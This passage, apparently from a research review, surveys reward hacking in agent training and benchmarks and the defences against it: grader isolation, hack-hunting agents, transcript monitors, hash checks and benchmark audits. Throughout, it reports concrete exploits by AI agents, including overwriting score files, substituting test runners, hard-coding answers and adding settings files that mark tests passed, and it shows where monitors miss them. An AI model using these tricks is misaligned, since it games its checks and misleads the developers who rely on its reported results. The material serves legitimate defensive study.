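Developers can also limit what the agent hands in. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for reinforcement learning at Amazon. When the agent stops, the training software computes a patch against the starting commit and leaves out files that configure the tests. An earlier agent had used such a file to bypass the tests.

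### At grading

Amazon's training software then grades the patch in a separate sandbox, which is newly created by default. It restores the official tests and applies the patch. Any modified library or background process stays in the agent's sandbox. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates a similar separation, in which only the files the task asks for reach the grader.

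The grader still has to run the submitted code, which can attack it from inside the new sandbox. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) treat this code as potentially hostile. In their benchmark, an agent extends its own program over 5 to 15 steps, and a separate container grades each step. The grader rebuilds the program from its source code so that developers don't have to trust a compiled file from the agent. It runs the program as an unprivileged user that can't write the score or read the expected outputs, and it ends the agent's processes before computing the reward.

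Attacks on early versions of the graders show why these restrictions matter. One submission started a background process that overwrote the score file with a 1. Another included its own test runner, which reported every test as passed. A third read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. Zeng and colleagues now send the score through a channel the agent can't write to and make sure their test runner loads first.

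A harness can detect a replaced grader by computing the file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and comparing it with the hash of the official version. Heiner and colleagues do this for their grader program. Zarov and colleagues rejected the method for tools inside their sandbox, because other tools in the same sandbox would have to compute the hash, and the agent could have altered those too. The same objection applies to sudo L7 if its harness uses the container's own tools for the comparison, although its flag for altered system packages partly addresses this problem.

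Protection can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents had to write a database server in the programming language Rust. The grader was supposed to run each submission in a jail, a restricted space inside the sandbox. The sandbox's restrictions prevented the jail from starting, so the grader silently ran the submissions with administrator rights and access to every file. One submitted server, supposedly written in Rust, only started another server written in Python.

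Zarov and colleagues now record a failed jail as a warning and continue grading, because an agent could otherwise disable the jail on purpose, turn every grade into an error, and end the session without a score. They also check the program when they build it. For Rust, the build forbids code that bypasses the language's safety rules, rejects programs that can start other programs, and runs offline with tools whose fingerprints the server has checked.

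Running the grader in a separate sandbox doesn't ensure that a submission does the work it is supposed to do. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One agent took an existing compiler that was available for part of the job, ran it on the public test programs, and stored the results in a table inside its submission. The grader used altered copies of those programs to catch such tables, but the alterations were superficial and the table matched all 518 copies. The submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest one. More substantial alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs. Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated test programs the complete solution.

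### Separating the author of the grader from the author of the solution

Developers can start isolating the grader while a task is still being created. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create training tasks for agents that operate ordinary computer software. If one model produces both the correct result and the code that checks it, the code tends to check for the steps the model took instead of the outcome the task requires. In the calendar task, for example, such a model might write a test that looks for the name of its own helper function. The test would reject other correct fixes and accept a useless function with the right name.

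They therefore divide the work between two models:

1. One model receives the task and writes two scripts. The first creates the starting state on one virtual machine, and the other creates a correctly completed state on a second machine.
2. A different model receives the task and access to both machines, but cannot see the scripts. It breaks the task into smaller criteria and writes code that gives a score between 0 and 1.
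3. A third model coordinates further rounds until, among other conditions, the reward code distinguishes the two states.
4. Several language-model judgments then assess each task for faults, including the risk of reward hacking. Another agent attempts the task to test whether it is solvable and whether the reward reflects success.

The process produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments. Wang and colleagues say it reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Because the reward code checks only the final state, it can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. Some checks may also be too loose.

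Performance improved steadily during training on these tasks, without the collapses that exploitable rewards often cause. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewards are stable. This is only indirect evidence that the barrier works, because the runs they compare differ in the amount of data, and none used tasks made without the barrier. They also ran each of their largest experiments only once.

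### Searching for weaknesses before training

Developers can look for remaining exploits by attacking their own environments. Xiaomi does this with what it calls a hack agent. Its developers give the agent examples from earlier training, such as recovering a solution from a cache, and the agent tries these while looking for new ones. The developers patch the exploits it finds, then run it again on the updated environments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent found many exploits that nobody had seen during training, and later rounds repeatedly exposed more. The developers stopped when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

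This stopping point depends on the attacker's skill. The model in training improves through millions of attempts and may find an exploit the hack agent missed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tries to compensate by letting a weaker attacking model read the grader's code, which the stronger model in training would not see. A second model repairs the faults, and the system checks each repair. The study reports fewer successful attacks, with little loss in legitimate task completion.

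Xiaomi continued to audit rollouts during training. For most of its coding tasks, a language-model grader compared all attempts at the same task and set an attempt's reward to 0 when it confirmed that the attempt had relied on a leaked or external answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models throughout training. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step if the share refers to the whole batch.

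It is unclear how much the hack agent contributed to the low rate, because Xiaomi had also cleaned the environments, told the model not to retrieve existing solutions, and trained it beforehand on examples in which it corrected its own attempts to cheat. The rate also excludes hacks that the grader missed. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, or roughly $330,000 of $2.6 million. Most of that money can't be assigned to security alone, because the grader also ranked honest solutions by quality.

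Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training, but code review missed many classes of defect that they first found in rollouts. In an open set of coding tasks from the MiMo project, they found that 519 of 2,698 tasks, about a fifth, still had the finished solution on the repository's main branch. Xiaomi's hack agent may not have screened these tasks.

### Defects that training revealed

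During training, Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched the records for access to grader files, commands that reached later commits, and downloads from code-hosting sites. They also looked for many sessions with identical scores, which often meant agents had found a constant answer that earned much of the reward. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and examined what it did.

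By the end, they had made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The main classes were:

| Defect | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls or resource limits end a session | 49 |
| The environment grades repeated submissions again | 48 |
| The grader is wrong or the task is impossible | 34 |
| An input that receives no grade ends the session | 24 |
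| Agents on the same team interfere with one another's files or grading | 24 |
| A safeguard blocks honest work, or the environment hides a result | 23 |
| One constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| A program passes its work to an existing tool | 15 |
| The agent can recover a solution, or the grader trusts files the agent can change | 14 |

A repository can appear in several rows. The counts depend on what the auditors searched for and don't show how often agents exploited each fault. Still, the largest class of reward hack was leakage through ordinary feedback, which a separate grading container would not have stopped. Many of the other defects were unrelated to cheating and gave honest agents the wrong reward.

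### False zeros and lost sessions

A false zero is a reward of 0 given to correct work, for example because the grading server ran out of memory. On a benchmark, a false zero slightly lowers the model's score, but in training it teaches the model to avoid what it did right.

Suppose two of eight attempts fix the calendar library. With the formula from Kim and colleagues, again ignoring the length adjustment, each correct attempt has an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If a fault turns one of the correct scores into a 0, that attempt gets an A of about −0.4, and the update makes its commands less likely even though they solved the task.

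Random faults of this kind would mostly add noise. But Zarov and colleagues point out that false zeros tend to depend on what the agent did. For example, if running the full test suite often exhausts the server's memory, the model may learn to stop running the suite.

This creates a conflict with failing closed, because a developer who scores every crash as 0 to deter deliberate crashes also trains on false zeros. The developer has to find out who caused the failure:

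- IQuest's design trains on errors that the model caused and ignores rollouts that failed because of the environment or harness. If the grader itself was at fault, the training system does not use the sample.
- Amazon's training software repeats a grading attempt when it recognizes an infrastructure failure, and draws a new sample if there is still no verdict. Failed tests score 0, as do patches that it cannot apply.

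Both approaches depend on correctly identifying what caused the failure. If an agent could fake an infrastructure failure, it could get another attempt instead of a score of 0.

### Costs and failures of the safeguards

Isolation can itself cause false zeros. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and 15 did not always receive the same verdict. For 11 of those 15, the verdict changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. An agent that wrote one of those 11 solutions could therefore lose its reward because of a network rule.

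Before training, Amazon's software can find such tasks by checking that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails under the same conditions the training run will use. It rejected two tasks because the empty patch passed. This check takes between 0.06 and 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task. The network guards also increased the median sandbox start time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds in tests that created one sandbox at a time.

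Integrity checks can block honest agents, since a comparison of system files may flag a harmless change. Zarov and colleagues therefore repeat a suspicious measurement before blocking anything, and evaluate it again at each call so that one mistaken flag doesn't block the rest of the session. They treat flags from checks on running programs as information only. This reduces false blocks, but tampering detected only by those checks would still be rewarded unless someone acts on the flag.

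Engineering labour may be the largest cost, but the reports give no figure for it in hours or money. The 305 fixes to the Avalon-M1 environments give some idea of the work, though that count excludes changes to the shared software and the sandbox platform.

Developers also have to test whether the safeguards are running. In one check at Amazon, all six sandboxes labeled as blocking outgoing traffic could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. In another, an unrelated program on the same cluster of machines could run commands inside protected sandboxes. A program with this access to a grading sandbox could have changed its files and the reward. The service now requires a separate access token for each sandbox and applies the label only when it also installs the network rules.

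## Experiments that lock the grader and test detectors

In 2024, Denison and colleagues investigated reward tampering by large language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. By 2026, researchers were testing specific locks and detectors. Because no model trains against the defence during these tests, researchers can repeat the same attack with a lock on and off, or run several detectors over the same recorded runs.

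### Locking the grader and the test data

RewardHackingAgents, the benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, tests two kinds of isolation separately and together. A language-model agent receives a small machine-learning project and has to improve the project's score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small images, and labeling sentences as positive or negative. Each project folder holds a training script, an evaluation script that computes the score, and the data, including the held-out test data. The agent proposes edits to these files. A program called the runner applies the edits, trains the machine-learning model and evaluates it.

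The benchmark has four access regimes:

- In the open regime, the agent can edit the evaluation script, and the training script can read the test data.
- Under the grader lock, the runner computes the score with clean copies of the scoring code from outside the folder. The agent can still edit its own copy, but this has no effect on the score.
- Under the data lock, any attempt to read the test data during training causes a permission error, which the runner logs.
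- The last regime combines both locks.

A scripted attacker tried both routes in 120 episodes per regime, 40 for each task. Atinafu and Cohen repeated this for two language models and got identical results.

| Regime | Successful tampering with the grader | Successful leakage of test data | Added median running time with unscripted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | (baseline) |
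| Grader lock | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 | about 25–31% |
| Data lock | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 | a few percent |
| Both locks | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | about 25–31% |

Each lock stopped only the attacks it was built for. Because those attacks are fixed scripts, the results don't show how hard the locks are to get around. The data lock, for example, intercepts file operations inside the program that runs the episode. Atinafu and Cohen point out that its log can miss a read by a separate program that the training script starts.

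The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 episodes with a control agent that changes nothing. This is an easy test, since an agent that edits nothing can't change the evaluation script. A harder test would use an honest agent that repairs a real bug in that script, which the benchmark would count as attempted tampering.

With the control agent, both locks together added only about 2% to the median running time. Atinafu and Cohen say the locks slowed the unscripted agents much more because those agents ran more evaluations, each of which needs another trusted computation of the score. The time a grader lock adds therefore depends on how often the agent requests a score.

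### What small models can show

The two unscripted agents were told only to improve the score. In 240 episodes per regime and model, they tried to change the evaluation script half the time and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of all episodes ended with a compromised score, often well above the trusted one, when the script's result counted as the score, but none did when the grader lock was on.

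The 50% attempt rate is hard to interpret because it pools the two agents, and the paper doesn't give a separate rate for each. It could mean that one agent edited the evaluation script in every episode and the other never did. If so, the figure reflects the design of one agent rather than a general tendency of language models. The definition of an attempt is also broad, because any edit to the evaluation script counts.

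The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, both far weaker than the coding agents of 2026. Experiments with them can show that a lock blocks edits nobody scripted, and that a request for a better score can be enough to prompt those edits. They can't show how often a current agent would tamper, or whether it would look for a third route after finding two blocked. The absence of leakage attempts is especially weak evidence, because a small model may not have come up with the idea.

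### How detectors work

Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use, and each kind of evidence has its own blind spot.

A hash check compares each protected file's hash at the start of the run with its hash at the end. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* uses this method for its test files. In the calendar task, the check would catch an agent that rewrites a test to accept the wrong weekday. It would miss an agent that edits the test and restores it before the run ends, or one that copies the expected answers into the library without changing the test. It would also flag an agent that corrects an outdated test.

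Reading a file doesn't change its hash, so detecting leakage requires an access log. Atinafu and Cohen's runner records each file that the episode reads or writes, along with the script responsible, and sorts the paths into categories such as training data and test data. Someone has to write the sorting rules, and a protected file that they leave out can leak without being flagged.

Another method is to recompute the score with clean code and compare it with the reported one. A difference shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. In the open regime, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 control episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, though the control agent had done nothing. Atinafu and Cohen therefore call a run compromised only if the evaluation script changed or the log contains a forbidden read. If the scores differ but neither of these occurred, they record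 the run as inconclusive.

Held-out tests apply the same idea to the submitted work. A solution that passes the tests the agent could see but fails the held-out ones may contain memorized answers or an ordinary bug.

Finally, a language model can read all or part of the run and judge it. The prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, contains examples of reward hacking, the transcript and an instruction to reason about it. The model then estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that the user would want to know about the run. The developer chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged, and a lower threshold catches more tampering but also flags more runs without tampering.

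A model that reads transcripts can in principle recognize a trick that no one put in a rule, but its verdict depends on the information it receives. The judge in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* receives the problem and the final code but not the agent's commands. It therefore can't detect that the agent edited a test file, and its verdict sometimes differs from the hash check's result for the same run.

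### Comparing detectors on the same runs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three of these methods with human review. For each of 154 difficult programming-contest problems, the agent was given a folder with the problem, an empty solution, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. It could edit all of these. Without the agent's knowledge, the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all commercial products from 2025.

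Detecting edits to the test files was nearly useless here because it missed every hard-coded answer, and these made up nearly all of the hacking. Only Gemini changed the test files. It deleted the test script in at least five runs, apparently to tidy up after its solution had passed, and rewrote the script once. Its solution was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues count the rewrite as reward hacking because it removed a time limit, but they don't count the deletions.

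The held-out tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics that work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed about as many hacks as they caught. Some submissions with hard-coded answers failed the visible tests, so they didn't fit the pattern of passing those but failing the held-out ones, and others passed both sets.

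Language-model judges, which read the problem and the final solution, did better. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on the Codex and Claude submissions, and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. The much older GPT-3.5 missed four hacks. On the nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers, every judge made mistakes, though Gabor and colleagues regard most of GPT-5's mistakes as debatable.

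These figures come from only 12 hacks among 308 submissions, so one more miss would lower a judge's recall by about eight percentage points. The human reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that some method had flagged. A hack that no method flagged would count as honest, so every judge's true recall may be lower than reported.

Contest problems are also an easy case for a judge, because the solution is one short file in which a list of memorized outputs stands out. Across all problems, GPT-5 flagged 1% of honest submissions and missed 16.7% of hacks. Gabor and colleagues compare these rates with results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found the same miss rate but a 4.6% false-positive rate on more complex tasks.

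Zheng and colleagues obtained a far worse result. They gave a model the task, transcript and outcome of each of 40 runs, but none of the evidence their infrastructure had recorded. Its verdicts were right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but often not whether the grader was sensitive to it or whether the attempt affected the reward. So how well a language model detects hacks by reading runs depends heavily on what material it is given and where the hack leaves traces.

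### Telling cheating from honest failure

A monitor that flags every unexplained score will also flag honest failures, which are usually far more common than tampering. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) introduces a task to measure this, in which an agent has to check a list of orders against delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence.

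To label each run, a program replays it, undoes the suspected manipulation in the final state and recomputes the score. Suppose one agent honestly works on six orders but gets three wrong, while another completes three correctly and deletes the rest. Both have a visible score of 1.0. When the program restores the deleted orders, the second agent's score falls to 0.5. The first agent's score stays at 1.0 because there is nothing to undo.

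In 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 14 contained an attempt at one of the two exploits and 35 were honest failures. Several monitors then judged the same runs from the full log and a summary of what each action had changed:

| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules, one per exploit | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that lists the two exploits | 13 | 20 |
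| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that defines manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt that lists the two exploits | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt that defines manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini separated the two groups better under both prompts. More evidence did not always help. With the effect prompt, removing the summary of changes increased the number of exploits Gemini caught from 9 to 11, but also added two false alarms.

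The fixed rules' perfect score means little by itself, because the rules apply the same definitions as the labels. Their weakness appears with an exploit they don't cover. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs in which the agent adds orders from outside the task to its list and completes those, raising the share of orders completed while required ones stay unfinished. He compared them with 25 honest runs that left the same number of required orders unfinished.

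The rules flagged none of the padded lists, and Gemini flagged none under any prompt. Gemini mentioned the extra orders in 82 of its 100 explanations but did not treat adding them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 padded lists, but every one of its explanations wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders. It flagged none of the 25 honest runs when it had only the log, but 15 when it also had the summary of changes.

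A flag raised for the wrong reason can still be useful, but a reviewer who reads the monitor's explanation would look for a deletion, find none and probably dismiss the flag. The result comes from one artificial task and one scripted version of the exploit. The monitor was a Gemini model with minimal reasoning, so a stronger one might do better. Still, the result suggests that developers should test a monitor on exploits its prompt doesn't mention before they rely on it to find new ones.

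### Planting opportunities to cheat

All of these comparisons need labels, and producing them takes human review, another model or a custom replay program. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the problem by planting the opportunity themselves, much like the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues proposed. They took text games such as Wordle, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi and added a simulated file system that the agent can explore. Software between the agent and the game sees every action and raises a flag when the agent uses one of four planted hacks:

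- It opens a hidden file with the solution.
- It exploits a bug in the game's code, which it can read. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the faulty code lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In a game against another model, it reads the opponent's instructions.
- It writes into a file whose contents go to the opponent on every turn.

The experiment tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each. A run counted as a hack if the agent used a planted opportunity at least once. On average, models exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution in 12.7% and wrote to the opponent in 3.8%.

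The averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but a model's record on one hack was a poor guide to its record on another. Grok opened the hidden solution in 56.3% of runs but never wrote to its opponent. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. A developer who tests a model for one kind of cheating therefore can't assume that the result applies to other kinds.

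In further experiments with five of the models, most hacked more often as the games became harder. This fits the deterrence inequality, in which tampering has the largest advantage over honest work on the hardest tasks. An explicit ban lowered the hacking rate for every model but did not end the hacking. Roth and colleagues also let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory. The models often needed several games to find the solution file, but once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again.

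The flags show with certainty what the agent did, but not why. The ordinary prompt gives the rules of the game but doesn't say whether the agent may read other files, so an agent may open one out of curiosity. A weak model may also make an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi without noticing the bug. Roth and colleagues argue that much of the hacking is deliberate. They cite repeated hacking and reasoning traces in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them.

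The rates also depend on how easy the designers made each hack to find, so they don't show how often models tamper in ordinary training. The method is more useful for testing other detectors. A developer can plant an opportunity to tamper, run a transcript monitor to classify the runs, and compare its results with the flags without a human reviewer.

### Attempts that fail

To train a detector on examples, a developer must first define tampering. Suppose an agent in the calendar task deletes a failing test but gets no reward because a second test fails. If the developer counts only successful hacks as tampering, this run goes into the training data as an example of honest work.

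*hacktrace* measures the effect of this choice on 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The model was told to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so the runs contain far more cheating than ordinary ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, examined the final files of most runs for signs of a shortcut, such as weakened tests or hard-coded outputs. A run with any such sign counts as an attempt, and it counts as a success if it also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set.

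The part of the training data where the model could edit its tests contained 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 were successes. The study trained seven detectors on each definition. It then measured how well they ranked runs on new problems by calculating AUC, the chance that a detector gives a shortcut a higher score than an honest run on the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

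Detectors trained on attempts distinguished attempts from honest runs almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.946 and 0.998. Those trained on successes had AUCs between 0.133 and 0.650. Most were below 0.5, meaning the detector usually rated an attempt as less suspicious than an honest run. Failed attempts were labeled honest in their training data and outnumbered successes by about 36 to 1, so these detectors probably learned to associate edited tests with honesty. Where the model could not edit the tests, most attempts succeeded, and training on attempts and training on successes gave more similar results.

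A failed attempt does the developer no harm at the time, but the same behaviour may earn a reward on the next task. Monitoring only the runs that passed saves money, but it has the same weakness as training on successes. Two of Claude's three hard-coded submissions to EvilGenie's sound problems failed the visible tests, so this kind of monitoring would have missed them.

The study also compares simple detectors with a language model. A statistical classifier that uses 22 features of the final files, such as changes to the tests and outputs copied from them, reached an AUC of 0.985 and took about a millisecond. Qwen3-8B, asked whether the run contained a shortcut, reached 0.785 and took about 36 milliseconds. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because the GPT-5.4 judge that produced the labels had seen some of the same features. A narrower classifier, which uses 15 features of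 the code's structure, reached 0.988 when the model could edit its tests but 0.500, no better than guessing, when it could not. Like the fixed rules for the order task, it detected only the kind of cheating its features covered. The study's main detector instead reads the internal activations that the coding model computes as it writes.

### Catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests whether training a model to have a good character makes its later misbehaviour harder to detect. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, one of which forbids gaming an evaluation. They then trained both this version and the original with reinforcement learning in coding environments where hacking earns reward. They used monitors only on the finished models, not during training.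 Any monitor can catch more by flagging more, so catch rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate, which the paper sets at 2%.

The test tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task description. No correct solution can pass, so every pass is a hack and no one has to review the labels. Three Claude models of increasing strength (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) read the transcripts, with and without the coding model's reasoning.

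On contest problems, the monitors caught most hacks, except for Haiku without access to the reasoning, which caught 86% of the original model's hacks and 61% of the character-trained models' hacks. On tasks from real software projects, all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks. When Khursheed and colleagues compared only the 70 software tasks that every model had hacked, the difference largely disappeared. The character-trained models had mostly hacked on different tasks, where the hacks were harder to recognize, and were not clearly better at hiding the same hacks.

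A monitor's recall thus depends on the mix of hacks as well as the monitor itself. Recall can fall after a developer changes the model or the tasks, even if the monitor stays the same and the model has never trained against it. Giving the monitor access to the model's reasoning does not reliably help. It made no difference to the two stronger monitors, and it helped Haiku on contest problems but lowered its catch rate on software tasks.

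The 2% false-positive rate is approximate. For the contest problems, Khursheed and colleagues set the threshold with 187 honest runs, so about four of them determine it. All the honest runs they used to set thresholds were successful and came from before the hacking training. If a monitor scores honest failures as more suspicious than honest successes, as some of Kezendirane's did, its false-positive rate on a full batch of rollouts would be higher.

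### When tampering is rare

The rarer tampering is, the larger the share of wrong flags. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rollouts, 1% of which involve tampering, through a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

$$0.80\times 100 = 80 \qquad\qquad 0.05\times 9{,}900 = 495$$

The monitor flags 575 rollouts, of which 80 (14%) involve tampering, and it misses another 20 that do. If 10% of all rollouts involved tampering, 64% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A benchmark in which half the runs are hacks, or a model told to pass by any means, can therefore make a monitor look much more reliable than it would be in ordinary training.

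The harm from wrong flags depends on how the developer uses them. If the developer drops all flagged rollouts from the update, training loses 5% of its honest rollouts, which is tolerable if they are a random sample. If the developer instead lowers the reward of flagged rollouts, the update punishes six honest rollouts for every one that tampered. As with false zeros, the damage is greater when the mistakes have something in common. For example, a monitor that tends to flag edits to test files would teach the model to leave outdated tests alone.

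Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising recall. Perfect recall with the same 5% false-positive rate would make 17% of flags correct, while 80% recall with a 0.1% false-positive rate would make about 89% correct. A second check on the flagged rollouts can have a similar effect. If it also had 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would confirm 64 of the 80 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two language models that read the same transcript probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to pair a transcript monitor with a hash check or an access log than with another transcript monitor.

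Few of these experiments are large enough to confirm such a low false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms. Atinafu and Cohen had 960 control episodes, all from an agent that did nothing. Gabor and colleagues had about 300 honest submissions, and Kezendirane's main comparison had 44 honest runs. The test set of *hacktrace* contains more than 32,000, but when a human annotator checked a sample of 305 labels, 3% appeared to be wrong. With that many label errors, a developer could not reliably measure a false-positive rate near 0.1%.

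## Audits of benchmark tasks and recorded runs

An audit examines existing tasks and runs, whereas most of the experiments above used tasks that researchers built to study cheating. Auditors can inspect a task package (the instructions, container files, tests and scripts that define a task) for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. They can also check recorded runs to see whether agents used any of these ways.

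The audits below mostly cover public benchmarks. Training tasks have the same parts, and one of the audited collections, SETA, generates tasks for training.

### Attacking a benchmark

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages:

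1. The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists its tasks and maps the points where an agent's output enters the grader.
2. It compares the code with eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents. These include an environment that agent and grader share, answers that ship with the task, and graders that trust output the agent could have forged.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and improves it until it gets the highest score on as many tasks as possible. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in an ordinary evaluation.

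BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving a single task. (Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an earlier round by the same team, with 100% on six of eight benchmarks.)

An agent can exploit SWE-bench Verified with nine lines of code. The benchmark runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container. Before grading, it restores a specified set of test files but leaves new files alone. A patch can therefore add a settings file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every test's recorded result to a pass. In MLE-bench, a submission that crashed the scoring code got a missing score, which later code did not treat as a failure. NetArena had published all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its parts.

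Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw in a shared grading script can do more harm than dozens that each affect a single task.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame the design of these two benchmarks, arguing that no patch to the scoring code can separate an agent from a grader that shares its environment. On the four benchmarks with the larger drops, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two. The design explanation is plausible, but it was proposed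 after seeing the results, and the paper also cites one of the four, SWE-bench Pro, as an example of failed isolation.

A near-perfect score for BenchJack means that a benchmark permits cheating, but not that ordinary agents cheat on it. BenchJack designs its exploits with access to all of the benchmark's code, which an agent in a normal run may not have.

### Telling agents to cheat

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections and added an instruction telling agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. A language model sorted the results of more than 40,000 attempts into hacks, honest solutions and failures. Bercovich and colleagues then ran another round of attempts on the 395 tasks with at least one hack and confirmed 331 tasks, or 18% of the original 1,860, as exploitable. Their dataset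 contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Sorting the attempts was necessary because an agent told to cheat may still solve the task honestly. In the final round, Claude did so in 42% of its attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini.

Many tasks had more than one weakness. In one SETA task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents passed by exploiting three separate weaknesses: they installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display, and replaced the program that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected sizes.

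The most common hack, found in 62% of the hacking runs, was a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 12% of these runs, the model replaced or patched system programs and libraries, and in 15% it read the grader's code or the answers. A run can fall into several categories, but weak tests were clearly a larger problem in these tasks than tampering, and isolating the grader does not fix weak tests.

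The count of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by an overlapping team, also describes an audit of 1,860 tasks with 3,632 hacks, but it reports a different number of exploitable tasks, 409 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reports that 47 of 89 tasks are exploitable, while *Terminal Wrench* reports 14. Some of the gap may come from tasks that appear in more than one collection.

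### Seven integrity conditions

BenchJack's flaw classes come from past incidents, so its scan is best at finding flaws that resemble known ones. BenchShield, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from the path between the agent's work and its score. At each boundary on that path, Zheng and colleagues asked what could cross it that shouldn't. The answers are seven conditions:

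| Condition | What it requires | How the calendar task could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected material | The container holds a readable copy of the hidden tests |
| Authority | The agent can't change anything that belongs to grading | The agent replaces a program that the grading script calls |
| Handoff | Only the declared deliverable enters grading | A settings file outside the deliverable affects the tests |
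| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | The agent writes the score file itself |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed results and skipped tests earn nothing | A crashed script counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and don't affect later runs | One attempt's log shows the hidden tests to the next |
| Adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the task as intended | A fix for a single date passes because the tests check no other |

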